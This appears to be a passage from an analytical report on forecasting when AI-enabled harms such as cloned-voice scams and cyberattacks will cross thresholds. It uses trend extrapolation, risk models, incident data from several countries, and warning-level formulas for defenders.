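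The estimate also depends on the scale used to project progress. A percentage can't keep rising in a straight line, and it often rises slowly at first. Suppose a model's score on a hard test goes from 2% to 4% in a year. At two points a year, it would take another 23 years to reach 50%. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which turns an S-curve into a straight line. On that scale, the score rose by 0.71 and has 3.18 to go, so at the same rate it would reach 50% in about four and a half years. Both estimates are uncertain, but the first assumes that the score rises in a straight line, which test scores rarely do.

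Even a scale in natural units can be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted mainly to the easier range would give dates that are too early for thresholds beyond it.

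### When the scoring makes the jump

Some apparent jumps in capability come from scoring each answer as right or wrong, with no partial credit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer has ten characters and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each character right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it scores 3%. At 80% it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The model's accuracy on each character can improve steadily while its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

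Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong characters instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also looked at reported jumps in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Later work showed that scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tests on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The pattern remained when they used continuous scores. Jason Wei, whose earlier work had popularised the idea of emergent abilities, replied that people want the right answer to a sum, and that an answer with most of the digits right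 is of little use to them.

Wei's point applies to many harms. For example, a password with one wrong character fails, and a bank either releases a payment or stops it. The evaluator should therefore forecast with a continuous measure and convert the result to pass-or-fail afterwards. Suppose a fraud needs ten steps to work, and AI's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 85% in a year. The success rate for the whole fraud then rises from 11% to 20%. Extending that overall rate in a straight line for two more years gives 38%, while extending the rate for each step the same way gives 95% per step and 60% for the whole fraud. If the attacker can retry a failed step, the rise will be less steep, so the evaluator also needs to know which failures end the attempt.

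### Risk models built on benchmarks

After forecasting AI's abilities, researchers still have to estimate how much harm those abilities would cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) sets out a method for this, which Murray and colleagues used to build their nine models of cyberattacks. The method is meant to support claims such as "if a model scores above X on this benchmark, expected yearly damage will probably exceed $1 billion".

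Each model starts with a particular kind of attacker, target and attack. The researchers split the attack into steps using a public catalogue of attackers' objectives, and assumed that every step has to succeed. They then used past incidents, security companies and specialists to make baseline estimates of each step's chance of success and the other factors in their harm formula, assuming AI gives no real help.

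The next stage is to estimate what each factor in the baseline would be if attackers had an AI system with a given level of hacking ability. Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the models, has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The hardest puzzle an AI system can solve stands for its general hacking ability. Most of the estimates came from a language model playing the role of experts. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity specialists also gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again.

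Each estimate has a best guess and a range, and the researchers combined the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from within its range, multiplies the values together and records the resulting damage. After thousands of rounds, the results form a distribution. To estimate a date, an evaluator would also draw a random future path for the benchmark score in each round and record the year in which the damage first passes the threshold.

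In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm above the baseline, and a system that could solve every benchmark task raised it further. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions because the uncertainty is so large. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable AI, which makes it harder to predict when a threshold will be crossed.

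Benchmark scores are a weak basis for predicting attacks. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so even their phishing model relies on tests of hacking. They also had few real AI-enabled attacks to check their models against. And they assumed that all attackers make full use of AI, so the dates their models give are closer to the earliest plausible date than to the most likely one. Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once AI models solve every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60%.

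These models seem most useful for finding out which estimate the date depends on. For that purpose a much smaller model is often enough.

### A date for the cloned-voice scam

Scams that use a relative's cloned voice should start growing quickly when a call costs less than it brings in. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a call brings in $3 on average, ignoring the cost of moving the money. A call now costs $12, including failed attempts and the time spent finding a recording and the right person to call, and that cost halves every year. The cost should reach $3 after log₂(12 ÷ 3) = 2 halvings, in December 2028.

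The table shows what happens when one input varies and the others stay at their best guesses. The evaluator is 90% sure that each input lies within its range.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Years until the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per call today | $12 | $8 to $18 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Average takings per call | $3 | $1 to $9 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Time for the cost to halve | 12 months | 8 to 18 months | 1.3 to 3.0 |

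The estimated date depends most on takings per call, which have little to do with AI. They depend on how many relatives check before paying, how many payments banks stop and how much money each victim has. If police records and drills with volunteer families narrowed the range to between $2 and $4.50, uncertainty about takings would shift the date by 1.2 years instead of 3.2. With these inputs, that would improve the estimate more than a better forecast of AI's progress.

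To combine the three ranges, the evaluator can give each input a lognormal distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The median is still close to December 2028, and 80% of the results fall between summer 2027 and summer 2030. In about 3% of all the runs, a call already costs less than it brings in. The evaluator should keep those runs in the report, because nobody in this example has measured the current cost precisely enough to rule them out.

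The date applies to an average call, so scams on families with more to lose could start growing sooner. Growth could also start later, because criminals need time to notice that a method has become profitable and to learn it.

### What happened to recent trends

All of these calculations assume the trend continues. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on its own unpublished code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right next piece of code therefore grew by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

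Someone extrapolating the old trend at the end of 2025 would have expected a fall of 0.11 to take five years, but at the new rate it takes eight and a half months.

The size of the break is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as about four to ten times, depending on how the researchers fit the trend. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample of code was small. The figures may also not account for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces. If the new pieces were longer and so harder to predict, the change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper by comparison.

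The break may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast rate is partly catch-up and should slow when the backlog runs out. A forecaster who replaced the old trend line with the new one would then predict the crossing too early.

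Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. For estimating when a harm will occur, it matters more whether the break appears in measures closer to the harm. According to Techkoll, two broad capability indices, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, show no matching break in 2026. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and using them better can raise test scores while loss hardly changes.

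The indices have also had breaks in their trends at other times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on Epoch AI's index in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The trend for the world's best model can therefore depend mostly on one company. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in three of its measures but not in a fourth, an index based on WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. An acceleration in one measure is therefore a reason to check the measure relevant to a given threshold, but not enough reason to change the estimated date for every threshold.

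### Forecasts that were too slow, and one that was too fast

Recent forecasters mostly didn't allow for such breaks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months".

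Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

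Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low percentages can climb, which is the same mistake as extending a straight line through 2% and 4%.

However, these forecasts are not independent. Most were about the same companies in the same 18 months, so underestimating a single acceleration would make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, instead overestimated the pace of progress. For example, it predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 85% by mid-2025, and it was 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about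 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65% of the pace, a change forecast for two years ahead takes about three.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society seem to have gone better than forecasts of its capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Estimating when a harm threshold will be crossed requires both kinds of forecast. For the cloned-voice scam, Todd's review gives us reason to expect the cost of a call to fall sooner than the trend suggests, but not to change the estimate of how many families check before paying.

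### Widening the range

An evaluator can estimate how much to widen a forecast's range by repeating the forecast on old data. They fit the trend to the data available two years ago, forecast the following year, then move the cutoff date forward and do it again. If the 80% ranges contained the real value only half the time, they were too narrow by a factor of about 1.9, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. If a measure's record is too short for many such tests, the evaluator can use the correction from a similar measure with a longer record.

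A wider bell curve still gives very little weight to a break like the one in OpenAI's loss, so it helps to include breaks as separate possibilities. In the cloned-voice example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the original inputs hold, a 20% chance that costs fall four times as fast as expected, and a 20% chance that they fall half as fast as expected. These weights are invented, and the factor of four is the low end of METR's range, used only to illustrate how large a break can be. The table shows the chance that the threshold has been crossed, to the nearest 5%.

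| By December | Original inputs | Allowing for a break |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 50% | 55% |
| 2029 | 80% | 75% |
| 2030 | 95% | 85% |

The middle of the forecast hardly moves, but the 80% range now runs from spring 2027 to mid-2031. The chance of a crossing within a year rises by about half, which matters a great deal to a bank that needs a year to prepare its defences. How fast costs fall now matters slightly more than takings per call, since it alone could put the crossing anywhere from six months to four years away.

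Measuring the cost again after six months would help distinguish the three possibilities. On the best guesses, a call would then cost about $8.50 if the original trend holds, $3 if costs are falling four times as fast and $10 if they are falling half as fast. The evaluator can then give more weight to the possibility whose predicted cost is closest to the new measurement, and recalculate the dates.

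## Checking predicted thresholds against what happened

Measuring costs again can correct the predicted date for crossing a threshold, but only records of the harm can show whether crossing it had the expected effect. Checking old predictions also shows where risk models tend to go wrong.

### How to test for a break

Before looking at the data, the evaluator writes down which figure should change, in which direction, by how much and by when. For example, the evaluator might predict that within a year of the cost per call falling below $3, reported losses to cloned-voice scams will be at least twice what the earlier trend implies. A prediction such as "AI will make fraud worse" is too vague to be proved wrong.

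The next step is to find a series that somebody recorded in the same way before and after the expected crossing. If the harm normally grows by a percentage, the evaluator fits a line to its logarithm:

ln y(t) = a + b × t + c × D(t) + d × (t − t₀) × D(t)

Here y is the number of incidents in month t, t₀ is the month of the expected crossing, and D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the trend before the crossing, c measures a sudden change in level, and d measures a change in the growth rate. The change should appear mainly in d if an activity has just become profitable, as more criminals take it up, and mainly in c if a company releases a tool to millions of people at once, as X did with Grok's image editing.

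Suppose monthly reports of a type of fraud start at 100 and grow by 2% a month, so the trend predicts 161 after two years. If past counts typically differed from the trend by about 10%, then 95% of counts at that point should fall between roughly 132 and 196. A count of 240 would stand out, while 190 would be within the normal range. It would take several months of such high counts to rule out a single freak event.

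Choosing the break date after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely. When there is no break, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. An evaluator who tried 20 dates would get at least one false alarm 64% of the time if the tests were independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

Even when the records show a real break, the harm itself may not have changed suddenly. A new law may require companies to report, publicity may prompt them to search their systems, or an agency may change what it counts. Comparing the records with a series that AI shouldn't affect can help separate these causes from a change in harm. Suppose reports of hacking triple while reports of lost laptops rise by half. If whatever raised the laptop reports raised the hacking reports by the same proportion, hacking itself has doubled.

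### The cybercrime surge that came late

In May 2025, Malcolm Murray, one of the researchers behind the nine cyberattack models described earlier, asked where all the AI-enabled cybercrime was. AI had been writing more convincing emails than people for years, and experts Murray surveyed in 2024 had forecast large increases in cybercrime by then. Losses reported to the FBI were rising, but not suddenly. Murray considered six explanations and rated how plausible each was.

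| Explanation | Murray's rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies' safeguards keep criminals from using the models | Low |
| Criminals are slow to adopt new technology | Low |
| Criminals are holding back to avoid a crackdown | Very low |
| AI does worse on messy real systems than in tests, and people have to fix its mistakes | Medium-high |
| Existing cybercrime already pays so well that changing methods isn't worth the cost | High |
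| AI helps with the early steps of an attack but not enough with the later ones | High |

The last three all imply that better models alone would change little until someone offered criminals a tool that handled most of an attack cheaply.

Something like that seems to have happened in 2026, although officials took a while to notice. In late September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase to match the number of flaws being discovered.

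Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which dated the change to September. It described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. If September is right, the NCSC took two to three months to report the rise. An evaluator who checked the prediction in October would have concluded that it had failed.

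A trend test requires numbers, so "marked rise" can't be used in one. The phrase also refers only to attacks that use AI. Some of the increase could come from existing attackers starting to use AI, in which case total attacks would have risen by less.

### Japan's 830 reports

Japan has the best figures. Its Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), reports of unauthorised access stayed below 200 a month from April to June 2026, passed 200 in July and reached 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a figure of 303 for September.

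That is an increase from about 10 reports a day in September to 52 a day in October, which the earlier growth doesn't explain. Reports were already increasing quickly, with companies filing 1,264 from April to September, about as many as in the whole previous fiscal year (1,256). Monthly reports grew from about 200 in July to 303 in September, or 23% a month. At that rate, the first 16 days of October would have brought about 190 reports, but the actual number was more than four times that.

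However, a single attack can produce hundreds of reports, because many companies store customer data with the same cloud providers. In November, an attack on one information service led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the 2,094 from April to mid-October.

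The same article describes a private survey in which breaches at such providers rose from fewer than 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November. This suggests that attacks increased, at least on shared services, and that the official total didn't rise only because each attack was counted more times.

Changes in the law are an unlikely explanation, since the duty to report dates from 2022. Changes in detection are harder to dismiss, because news of large leaks probably prompted companies to inspect their systems, and the ones that found an old intrusion would have reported it in October. The Commission could check this by sorting the reports by date of break-in instead of date of discovery.

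News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* (2026) gives a different explanation: the Japanese language used to make the country's companies difficult targets for foreign hackers, and AI has removed that protection. This may have contributed, but AI models could write good Japanese long before October 2026, and breaking into a cloud provider through a software flaw takes little Japanese. If language were the main cause, scams that depend on conversation should have risen most, and English-speaking countries should have seen a much smaller increase.

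Japan's reports do show a jump. There was very probably a jump in attacks behind it, but a smaller one than the reports suggest.

### Better models, cheaper models or resold access

On 5 December, the FBI warned that criminals had been running AI-enabled campaigns against governments, police and critical infrastructure since at least October. It named no victims or culprits (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). Another US agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" incidents but gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026). These statements confirm that attackers are using AI, but there is no earlier figure to compare them with.

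The warnings are more useful for working out the cause. Much of the FBI's warning is about ARTEX, a free program for testing network security, released in July. It uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps, although people still choose the targets. The FBI traced its misuse back to at least August.

The NCSC says attackers can work faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost largely because such programs are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorised access to AI companies' models). It also says that the attackers are using familiar weaknesses and that the programs do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do.

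This makes it unlikely that a new kind of attack caused the surge, but better models could still have caused it. Attackers were already misusing a similar program, HexStrike, in September 2025, and no comparable surge followed. The models that such programs relied on may have been too weak or too expensive then. In April 2026, two closed models made large advances in hacking, and open models were four to seven months behind. An open model could therefore be expected to match them between August and November, when the attacks rose.

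The match is suggestive, but such matches are easy to find afterwards, and nobody seems to have published this prediction beforehand. Kimi K3.1 Pro could not have started a rise in September or October, because its weights only became public in November.

The contribution of resold access is the hardest to judge, because there are no good figures on how much of it attackers buy. That they buy it at all suggests Murray may have been too quick to dismiss safeguards, since attackers who could do everything with open models would have little reason to pay a reseller. AI companies could test whether resold access matters by closing many resellers' accounts at once and seeing whether attacks fall.

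Cheap models and ready-made programs seem the most likely combination. They also fit the explanations that Murray rated highly, because the programs link the steps of an attack and the cheaper models reduce its cost. The effect may be hard to reverse. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, yet 7,596 of the 8,427 publicly visible installations found between June and late November first appeared after that date. Some of those belong to researchers.

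The experts who had forecast a surge by May 2025 were wrong about the date by about 16 months. An evaluator should score that as a failed forecast but keep the risk model, correcting it for the steps AI could not yet do.

### More software flaws, and about the same share exploited

AI has also made it much easier to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use. A simple risk model would predict more attacks as more flaws become known. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded that year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports another count, of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI.

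An administrative change probably explains at most a small part of the jump. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these figures, points out that more organisations can now issue the official numbers that identify flaws, so more flaws enter the records. But that change has been gradual, while monthly records doubled between January and August 2026.

The share of recorded security flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, by VulnCheck's count. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the share was about 1% in July for flaws that AI discovered. A prediction that AI would make a typical flaw more likely to be exploited would have been wrong so far.

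But a constant share of a growing total is a growing number:

exploited flaws = recorded flaws × share exploited

If 1.4% of the 48,150 flaws from 2025 were exploited, that would be about 670. By mid-November, VulnCheck had already listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026, about twice as many. A percentage as low as 1.4% therefore doesn't rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws.

Other counts show smaller increases. The table compares monthly averages for 2025 with those for January to August 2026.

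| What the source counts | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded flaws | 4,013 | 7,235 | +80% |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 10.6 | 17.6 | +67% |
| Exploited flaws (Zero Day Clock) | 71 | 84 | +19% |

Google's figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. The 2025 rate would have produced about 85 in eight months, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. Zero Day Clock combines several public catalogues, which include many more flaws.

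Most of the increase in Google's data was in flaws that were already public. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that zero-days, which attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, rose only from 8 to 11 a month. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 2.5 other exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. We would expect this if attackers use AI mainly to turn published fixes into attacks, which Google's researchers think is possible.

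Attackers also seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But some of that drop could be due to rapid growth in the number of new flaws. When more of the flaws available to attackers are recent, the median can fall even if attackers work no faster.

The number of recorded flaws has risen sharply. The number of exploited flaws has also grown, but sources differ on how much. Neither number measures harm directly, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against 10,000. If automation lets them attack three times as many organisations with each flaw, attacks will triple, but the number of exploited flaws and the 1.4% will stay the same.

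### Deepfake and voice-clone fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has published total reported losses for many years, which makes it possible to look for a break.

| Year | Reported losses | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | more than $20 billion | at least 20% |

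Losses grew fastest before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They have kept rising since, but more slowly in percentage terms, so the series shows strong growth and no upward break.

The chart could still hide a real effect of AI. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of losses in 2025, or about 4% of the total. Even if AI caused all of those losses, the total would still have grown by at least 15% that year without them. Growth varies so much from year to year that a contribution of five percentage points would not be visible on the chart.

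The share of people reporting fraud to the US Federal Trade Commission who said they had lost money jumped from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed at about 2.6 million. More convincing scams could explain the jump, but so could a fall in reports from people who noticed a scam in time. Total reported losses rose by 25%, less than the rise in the number of people losing money, so the average loss fell by about a tenth. Most of these reports don't show whether the fraudster used AI.

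Other countries' figures don't follow the spread of AI either. Singapore's police recorded about S$1.1 billion in scam losses in 2024, 71% more than in 2023, but losses in the first half of 2025 were about 13% lower than a year earlier. In Britain, the banking association UK Finance reported that losses from scams in which victims send the money themselves fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024. Fraudsters in both countries could use the same voice-cloning tools as those in America. The British fall is some evidence that checks by banks can outweigh better fakes, though other things changed too.

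There is no clear pattern in the data on cloned-voice scams. Americans reported losing about $5 million to such calls in 2025, and a single deepfake fraud can exceed that. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. When a few cases account for most of the losses, the number of victims is a better measure for finding a sudden change than the amount of money lost.

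### Elections

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators feared that deepfakes would mislead enough voters to change results. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Sam Stockwell and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 AI fakes that spread widely during the British general election campaign, and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no evidence that any of these changed a result.

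In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that half of the deepfakes, which came from around the world, had no deceptive purpose. For example, a candidate might use AI to translate a speech. They judged that people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers can only label the fakes they recognise, but even several times that share would be small.

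The best-known attempt was an automated call in January 2024 that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. It reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people. Even if it had reached 25,000 and kept one in 20 of them at home, those 1,250 people would have equaled about 1% of the votes cast in the Democratic primary. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news report showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she went on to win with 63% of the vote.

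This evidence is fairly strong against large effects but weak against small ones. Final opinion polls often miss the result by several percentage points, so nobody could tell from the result alone whether a fake had moved the vote by one point. There are also few elections to compare, and each has different candidates and issues.

Online manipulation can disrupt an election without convincing deepfakes. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate. The allegations were mainly about efforts to show the candidate to more people. Reaching people is also the main obstacle to AI persuasion. Chatbots are persuasive in experiments that pay participants to talk to them, but very few users asked Claude for a voting recommendation, even five weeks before the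 2026 American midterm elections.

It is unclear from the data whether AI-made material has changed how people vote. It has become a normal part of campaigns without the jump in harm that people feared. To learn more, an evaluator could agree with several platforms before future elections on what to count, such as how many people saw each fake before the platform removed it. The evaluator could also survey voters who saw a fake and similar voters who didn't.

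### What incident records miss

Complaint figures depend on victims noticing a crime and reporting it. If 10% of victims report in one year and 15% in the next, reports rise by half even if the number of victims stays the same. Surveys that ask a random sample of people whether they have lost money to fraud can help distinguish a rise in fraud from a rise in reporting.

Figures that count only crimes involving AI have a worse problem, because they miss cases where the victim doesn't realise AI was involved. Suppose there are 1,000 cloned-voice scams in a year and 60% of victims recognise the clone afterwards, giving 600 recorded cases. The next year there are 2,000 scams, but the voices are better and only 25% of victims recognise them, so the official count falls to 500 even though the crime has doubled. When fakes are almost indistinguishable from real voices, it therefore makes more sense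 to track all phone fraud than only the part that victims attribute to AI.

Technical records have gaps too. Some researchers connect decoy computers, called honeypots, to the internet to see what attackers try. Zero Day Clock notes that the honeypots it uses have recorded attacks on only about a quarter of the flaws known to be exploited. They have recorded attacks on 2% of those in operating systems and none of those in Apple's products. Its lists of exploited flaws give the date a catalogue added each flaw, which may be long after the first attack.

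Failed attempts often go unrecorded, although they can give early warning of a threshold. In one campaign that used ARTEX, attackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. A record of successful break-ins would show only those nine, and it might not show a rise from 200 targets to 2,000 if defences improved at the same time.

An evaluator with two separate lists of victims can estimate the total number of victims, including those on neither list. Suppose banks know of 200 victims of a scam, the police know of 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The banks' list includes 30 of the 150 victims known to the police, or 20%. If it includes the same share of all victims, there are about 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. People who tell their bank are probably more likely to tell the police,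 so the true number is probably higher.

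## Setting a warning level and deciding what it triggers

Incident records arrive late and miss many cases, so defenders also need a signal that comes before the harm. This signal, called a warning level, is a measured value set below a harm threshold to give them time to act. To set it, somebody first has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

### From acceptable harm to a test score

A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, while a capability threshold is a test result that triggers action. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold from American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Most AI companies have set only capability thresholds.

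Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving the capability threshold from the risk threshold. Suppose a regulator will accept up to $20 million a year in extra losses from some type of scam. A risk model estimates those losses at $3 million if AI scores 60 on a relevant test, $8 million at 70, $20 million at 80 and $150 million at 90. The capability threshold is then 80. In this example it is also the harm threshold, because losses grow much faster beyond it. A regulator who would accept only $8 million would set the capability threshold at 70, but the harm threshold would still be 80.

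Without the risk model, nobody would know why the threshold is 80 or when to change it. If banks found a way to halve the losses at every score, a score of 80 would correspond to $10 million in losses, and the capability threshold could rise. Koessler and colleagues say that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause great harm but not how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict. A common unit such as dollars helps a company notice if it is accepting, say, ten times as much expected harm from fraud as from hacking.

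The main objection to risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model can choose assumptions that produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but to base most decisions on capability tests. That seems right for now. The case for risk thresholds is stronger for fraud than for rare catastrophes, because evaluators can use each year's fraud losses to correct their estimates.

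### The warning-level formula

Acting when AI reaches the harm threshold is too late if the response takes a year. The warning level therefore has to be lower:

warning level = harm threshold − (yearly gain × years needed to respond) − margin for measurement error

Suppose the harm threshold is a score of 80, scores rise by 10 points a year, defenders need one year, and the margin is 4 points. The warning level is 80 − 10 − 4 = 66. If AI scores 60 today, it should reach 66 in about seven months. Defenders would then have 1.4 years before it reaches 80, about five months more than they need.

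If progress doubles to 20 points a year, the warning level should be 80 − 20 − 4 = 56, which AI has already passed. An evaluator who keeps the old level of 66 won't give the warning for another three and a half months. AI will reach 80 about eight months after that, so the defences will be nearly four months late. If the test also understates AI's true score by 4 points, the defences will be six months late.

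Recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low, so it makes sense to forecast the yearly gain at the high end of the plausible range and to recalculate the warning level after every test.

The margin has to cover random noise in test scores and also their tendency to be too low, because users often get more out of a model than its testers did. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Tests of manipulation need an especially wide margin, since Akbulut and colleagues found that results varied by country and topic.

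### False alarms and missed crossings

How wide the margin should be also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that waiting for the next test would make the response too late. Let *F* be the cost of starting now if it turns out there was no hurry, and *M* the cost of waiting if there was. Starting now is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, defenders should start once *p* exceeds 10%. Suppose the errors in the score example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. To keep the chance of a late warning to 10%, the warning level must then be about 5 points below 70, at 65. The level falls to 61 if a missed crossing is 99 times as bad, and it stays at 70, with no margin, if the two mistakes are equally bad.

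Responses differ in how long they take and how much a false alarm costs, so each should have its own warning level. When the measure is a cost that keeps halving, the formula becomes

warning cost = threshold cost × 2^(time needed ÷ halving time) × margin factor

In the cloned-voice example, a call costs $12, the cost halves every year, and the scam should start growing quickly when the cost reaches $3. The ranges given earlier for costs and takings imply a combined error of about a factor of two. The table uses invented times and cost ratios to show when to start three possible responses.

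| Response | Time needed | Cost of a missed crossing, compared with a false alarm | Start when a call costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise families to agree on a code word | 3 months | 19 times as much | $11.20 |
| Banks build a system for delaying payments | 12 months | 3 times as much | $9.60 |
| Banks apply the delay to all customers | 1 month | The same | $3.20 |

The advice to families should start in a little over a month. It takes less time to prepare than the banks' system for delaying payments, but it should start earlier because unnecessary advice does almost no harm. Delaying everyone's payments would annoy millions of people, so banks should wait until they are fairly sure the delay is needed. If the cost of a call halved every six months instead, banks should have started building the system when a call cost about $19.

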